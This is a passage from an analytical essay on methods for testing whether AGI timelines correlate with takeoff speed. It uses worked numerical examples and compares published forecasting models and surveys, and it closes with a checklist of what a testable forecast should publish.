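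Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, that brings the Automated Coder forward by about six months, if the trend is exponential. His median moved by about a year and a half in total, from late 2029 to mid 2028, partly because he also raised his estimate of how fast time horizons were growing.

Kokotajlo kept the same definition but changed his empirical belief about how capable an AI must be to meet it. His date moved just as it would have if he had chosen a less demanding definition, so a reader who saw only the two dates couldn't tell which change had moved it.

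### Move the thresholds

Even if everyone uses the same two thresholds, the correlation may depend on which two they use. We can check this by keeping the trajectories fixed, moving the AGI threshold through a reasonable range and recalculating the correlation each time, then doing the same for ASI. In the four forecasts, the correlation is +1 for every pair of milestones, because the slow trajectory takes twice as long as the fast one to reach each milestone.

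Suppose instead that the slow trajectory reaches strict AGI in year 9.5, with its other dates unchanged.

| Shared meaning of "AGI" | Fast trajectory: timeline and takeoff (years) | Slow trajectory: timeline and takeoff (years) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 and 3 | 4 and 6 | +1 |
| Strict | 4 and 1 | 9.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

Everyone agrees on the labels in both rows. The slow trajectory has a very long middle and a short final stage, so the sign of the correlation depends on whether takeoff includes the middle. Even with fixed thresholds, each pair of milestones has its own correlation between timelines and takeoff speed.

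This test can show that a result is fragile, but not which pair to use. It also requires the whole trajectory, or at least dates for many milestones. The size of a ten-point shift depends on the scale, so it's better to move between named levels of performance, such as AI that can do 90%, 95% or 99% of remote jobs.

The closest thing to a published version is the AI Futures Project's August 2026 comparison of three ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, based respectively on time horizons, coding uplift and the leading AI company's revenue. All three gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. But the forecasters chose the inputs by judgement and say they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The comparison also looked only at the date of a single milestone, so it doesn't show whether the correlation with takeoff would hold for a different one.

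### Leave a gap between the intervals

The timeline ends where takeoff begins, so moving the AGI milestone lengthens one and shortens the other. We can avoid this by comparing two intervals that don't share an endpoint, such as the time from now to weak AGI and the time from strict AGI to ASI. The first interval is two years on the fast trajectory and four on the slow one, and the second is one year on the fast trajectory and two on the slow one, so the correlation is again positive.

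The gap helps if people still disagree a little about the first milestone. Suppose Ann and Carl read the definition of weak AGI leniently and date it six months too early, while Ben and Dana read it strictly and date it six months too late.

| Forecaster | Time to weak AGI (years) | Weak AGI to ASI (years) | Strict AGI to ASI (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
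| Carl | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Dana | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 |

The time to weak AGI has a correlation of 0.71 with the length of a takeoff that starts at weak AGI, and 0.89 with the length of one that starts at strict AGI. The correct value is 1 in both cases. When there is a gap between the end of the timeline and the start of takeoff, disagreement about weak AGI still weakens the correlation, but it no longer shortens takeoff whenever it lengthens the timeline.

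This protection disappears if the same people are strict about every milestone and progress is speeding up, because they will then report a later first milestone and a shorter final interval. The test also leaves out the gap between weak and strict AGI, so it will miss most of the link if early AGI mainly speeds up progress within that gap.

### Change one cause at a time

In a simulation, we can keep the thresholds fixed, change one assumption about how AI develops, and see whether the timeline and takeoff speed both change. If they do, the model contains a real coupling.

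Burtsev's experiment with the recursive gain, the strength of AI's feedback on its own development, is a clean example. His results also show why one number can't summarise the link between timelines and takeoff speed. Raising the gain from 0 to 0.5 shortens takeoff by about 7.2 years for every year it cuts from the timeline, compared with only about 0.6 years when the gain rises from 6 to 15.

Physical limits can also affect takeoff alone. Burtsev considers a world in which chips, power and data centres can't keep up with AI software. He defines physical headroom as the computing capacity available when the software reaches AGI, divided by the capacity AGI needs. For illustration, he assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much capacity as AGI, and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. With a recursive gain of 3, these assumptions imply the following dates.

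| Physical headroom | Years to AGI | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.75 | 14.1 | 18.4 |

Reducing headroom from 8 to 2 makes takeoff almost four years longer without changing the date of AGI. Reducing it further delays both milestones. Someone who tested only the first change would conclude that headroom doesn't link timelines and takeoff.

Changing several causes at once makes a test harder to interpret. Burtsev's comparison of closed laboratories, an open ecosystem and global competition changes the feedback delay, how improvements spread and, in two of the three cases, the amount of research effort. Across the three cases, takeoff length correlates at 0.46 with the AGI date and 0.95 with the ASI date, but it is unclear from either figure which difference was responsible.

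When a simulation varies many settings at random, the correlation also depends on how widely each one varies. For example, the strict milestone from the four forecasts gives timelines of four and eight years and takeoffs of one and two years. Suppose takeoff might also last longer for some reason unrelated to the timeline, with even odds on each trajectory.

| Possible extra length of takeoff | Takeoffs after a 4-year timeline (years) | Takeoffs after an 8-year timeline (years) | Correlation |
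|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Twice as long | 1 or 2 | 2 or 4 | 0.69 |
| Five times as long | 1 or 5 | 2 or 10 | 0.43 |

Halving the pace doubles both numbers in every row. The correlation falls only because the modeller is less certain about something else. Two groups could therefore agree about how timelines affect takeoff and still publish very different correlations.

The AI Futures Project's current model, in its preferred mode, derives the capability required for an Automated Coder from today's coding uplift and how fast that uplift is growing. Changing either input may therefore move the capability threshold as well as the trajectory, even though the written definition stays the same. A user who wants to hold the required capability fixed for this test needs to check that the threshold hasn't moved.

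### Fix the start date

Another test is to give everyone the same start date, as Cotra did in Planned Obsolescence by assuming automated science in mid-2028. Differences in their answers then can't come from differences in their timelines.

A test has to fix both the date and the milestone. Ben and Carl both expect "AGI" in year 4, but Ben reports a one-year takeoff and Carl, who defines AGI more loosely, reports a six-year one. If we ask them both about strict AGI in year 4, Ben still answers one year, but Carl has to imagine a future he doesn't expect.

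The method has a weakness. On the slow view that Cotra describes, AI greatly speeds up its own progress only once it has also automated the physical work behind it, such as making chips. People who hold this view probably expect automated science later than 2028, so to answer the question they have to decide which of their other beliefs to give up. They might imagine, for example, that AI research turned out to be easier than they thought, which could also make takeoff faster.

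A survey that uses a single start date also can't reveal a correlation, because the date never varies. A better survey would ask each person how long takeoff would last if AGI arrived in 2028, then ask again for 2035. Someone who gives a longer takeoff for 2035 believes that later AGI goes with slower takeoff. Differences in how people define the milestone matter much less in this design, because we compare each person's two answers with each other. The remaining risk is that someone imagines a different milestone the second time.

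The equivalent test for a simulation is to keep only the runs that reach the milestone in a chosen year, as the AI Futures Project did for superhuman coders in 2027. A full test would repeat this with several different milestone years and compare the spread of takeoff lengths.

None of this shows what would happen if someone changed the start date. Suppose we don't know which trajectory we're on, and then learn that strict AGI will arrive in year 8. We can infer that we're on the slow trajectory and that takeoff will last two years. Now suppose we're on the fast trajectory, but governments stop all AI progress for four years and then let it continue as before. Strict AGI again arrives in year 8, but takeoff lasts only one year. It could be even shorter if computing power accumulated during the halt.

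### Measure the labels and correct for them

If we have only the forecasters' own AGI dates and can't ask all of them about a shared milestone, we can still reverse the earlier formula if we know how much their labels differ. We add the variance of the label differences to the covariance and subtract it from both the timeline variance and the takeoff variance.

In the four forecasts, we can use the halfway point between weak and strict AGI as the reference, which is year 3 on the fast trajectory and year 6 on the slow one. Ann's label is one year early and Ben's one year late, while Carl's is two years early and Dana's two years late. The variance of these differences is (1 + 1 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. The corrections are:

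- Covariance: −1 + 2.5 = 1.5
- Variance of the timeline: 4.75 − 2.5 = 2.25
- Variance of the takeoff: 3.5 − 2.5 = 1

The corrected correlation is 1.5 / √(2.25 × 1) = +1, as it should be.

This works perfectly only because we know the differences exactly. A researcher who didn't know them might assume that weak and strict AGI are the same number of years apart on both trajectories.

| Assumed gap between weak and strict AGI | Variance of the labels | Corrected correlation |
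|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 years | 1 | 0 |
| 3 years | 2.25 | +0.71 |
| 4 years | 4 | Impossible |

If the researcher assumes a two-year gap, the correction hides the relationship completely. If they assume a four-year gap, the takeoff has a negative variance, an impossible result that at least shows the correction is too large. The method also assumes that what people mean by AGI is unrelated to what they expect to happen, but Todd's reasons for preferring a strict definition suggest that this isn't always true.

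The best way to measure the differences is to ask people to date both their own version of AGI and a common reference milestone. If everyone dates both, we can use the reference dates and skip the correction. The correction is most useful for old forecasts, or for a large survey in which only some respondents can answer the extra question.

### Look at the shape of the trajectory

Takeoff speed can be described by the shape of progress rather than by a number of years. The AI Futures Project uses a parameter, b, to describe whether each doubling takes less time than the last. This doesn't require an AGI threshold, so people can't distort it by choosing different thresholds.

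Another measure of this kind is the return to research effort, r, which applies once AI has automated all of AI research. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the AI workforce grows faster than improvements get harder to find, and fades if r is below 1. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty.

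The two measures are closely related. In a simple model, software efficiency doubles r times whenever the total research effort so far doubles, and the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 0.89 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 0.72 times as long if r is 1.9.

But measuring takeoff speed by shape can miss a real coupling. Suppose AI's ability doubles between now and weak AGI, again by strict AGI, and again by ASI. The doublings take two, two and one years on the fast trajectory, and four, four and two on the slow one. The last doubling takes half as long as the one before it on both trajectories, so their shapes are identical. A researcher comparing shapes would find no relationship with timelines, even though the time between any two milestones is twice as long on the slow trajectory.

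The shape also depends on how we score capability. The next table shows the fast trajectory on three scales that all put the milestones in the same order.

| Milestone | Year | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak AGI | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Strict AGI | 4 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| ASI | 5 | 40 | 50 | 65 |

On scale 1, progress speeds up from 5 points a year to 20. On scale 2 it stays at 10, and on scale 3 it slows from 20 to 5. But AI reaches every milestone in the same year on all three scales, so the timeline and takeoff duration don't change. This is the main advantage of measuring takeoff between named abilities.

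*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a real example from chess. Researchers usually rate chess programs with Elo scores, which have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, and a program's strength relative to a fixed opponent's gives its odds of winning. Researchers could equally measure progress by those odds, which have risen roughly exponentially.

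The choice matters for coding uplift too. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated, uplift itself doubles faster each time, taking 7.9 months to go from 2 to 4, 6.1 months from 4 to 8, and 5.5 months from 8 to 16.

Ord shows that what he calls singular growth, in which capability reaches infinity at a finite date, is more robust to a change of scale than other features of the curve's shape. Some models of self-improving AI grow this way. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, but such a model could still fit for a while. If capability grows this way on one scale, its logarithm does too. The same holds for any two scales where growth without limit on one means growth without limit on the other. Growth that is only faster than exponential can look slower on another scale.

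Even this can mislead if the scale covers only a narrow range of abilities. If we score AI by the average time between its mistakes, the score becomes infinite when AI is 100% reliable on the tasks tested. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could in principle also go to infinity while AI still lacked abilities that the tasks don't measure, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

A few observed doublings are also weak evidence about later ones. Suppose the first takes 12 months and the second takes six. If each doubling continues to take half as long as the last, ten doublings take about 24 months. If the nth doubling instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), ten doublings take about 35 months. Doublings get shorter in both cases, but only the first case gives singular growth, with infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

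Ord thinks the length of the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, is critical. For example, if it takes at least three months to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher, growth can be extremely fast but not singular. He thinks generation times will probably stop falling at some point, so forecasters should be cautious about assuming that b will stay below 1.

### Which tests people have run

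| Test | Closest published attempt | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same thresholds | AI Futures Project forecasters date the same milestones | Enough forecasters to calculate a correlation |
| Moving thresholds | AI Futures Project locates one milestone in three ways | Other milestones, and any correlation |
| Separate intervals | AI Futures Project compares b with a milestone date | A comparison of two intervals in years |
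| One cause at a time | Burtsev varies the recursive gain | Evidence about the gain's real value |
| Fixed start date | Planned Obsolescence and AI Futures Project | Several start dates |
| Correcting for labels | Apparently none | Measurements of what forecasters mean by AGI |
| Shape | AI Futures Project compares b across runs | The same comparison on other scales |

Several models are open enough for outsiders to test them further. Burtsev has published his code, and the AI Futures Project lets visitors to its website enter their own assumptions. METR has released the notebook for its eight-parameter model, but the model's sensitivity analysis covers only half of the one-cause test because the model doesn't include takeoff.

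Davidson's model may be the best one for testing the effect of moving thresholds, because it tracks the share of tasks that AI can automate. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where users can change the model's parameters. The site also summarises 10,000 simulation runs and shows which parameters matter most. The code is public as Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, although its developers warn that it needs tidying. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* updates the model's inputs, raising the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold.

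Not every public model would help. *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, the code for *AI 2027* shared by the GitHub user uvafan, simulates timelines and takeoff separately, with separate settings. Nothing connects a particular timeline run to a particular takeoff run, and pairing them at random would give a correlation near zero, whatever the forecasters believed.

Researchers could apply the same-thresholds test to the survey by Grace and colleagues by matching each respondent's answers, because everyone who forecast HLMI read the same definition. This would cover far more people than the AI Futures Project's forecasters.

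### What a forecast should publish

Many forecasts leave out details that these tests need. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making predictions, but calls for more precise ones that include earlier milestones. It had to define "powerful AI" before giving it a roughly 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

Readers also need to know who made a forecast and what it assumes. Several newspapers treated the default forecast on the AI Futures Project's website as Kokotajlo's view, but it used Eli Lifland's settings. Until August 2026, the group hadn't made clear whether its dates allowed for government action to slow AI down. Some of its forecasters assumed no slowdown, although its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts took one into account. All of them now forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as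 is technically feasible.

Forecasters can't supply all the data themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that better estimates of r require data on how AI companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report these figures to governments and independent auditors. Ord suggests also requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

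A forecast that others can test should include:

- a written definition of each milestone, with the measurable performance that the forecaster thinks would meet it
- dates for at least four milestones, so that others can move the thresholds and leave a gap between intervals
- all the dates from each simulation run, kept together, including runs that never reach a milestone
- expected takeoff lengths for at least two different start dates
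- the range of each setting, and any correlations the forecaster assumed between settings
- the scale used to measure capability or acceleration
- whose view the forecast represents, and whether it assumes a deliberate slowdown
- for a revised forecast, the date that the new evidence would give with the old thresholds
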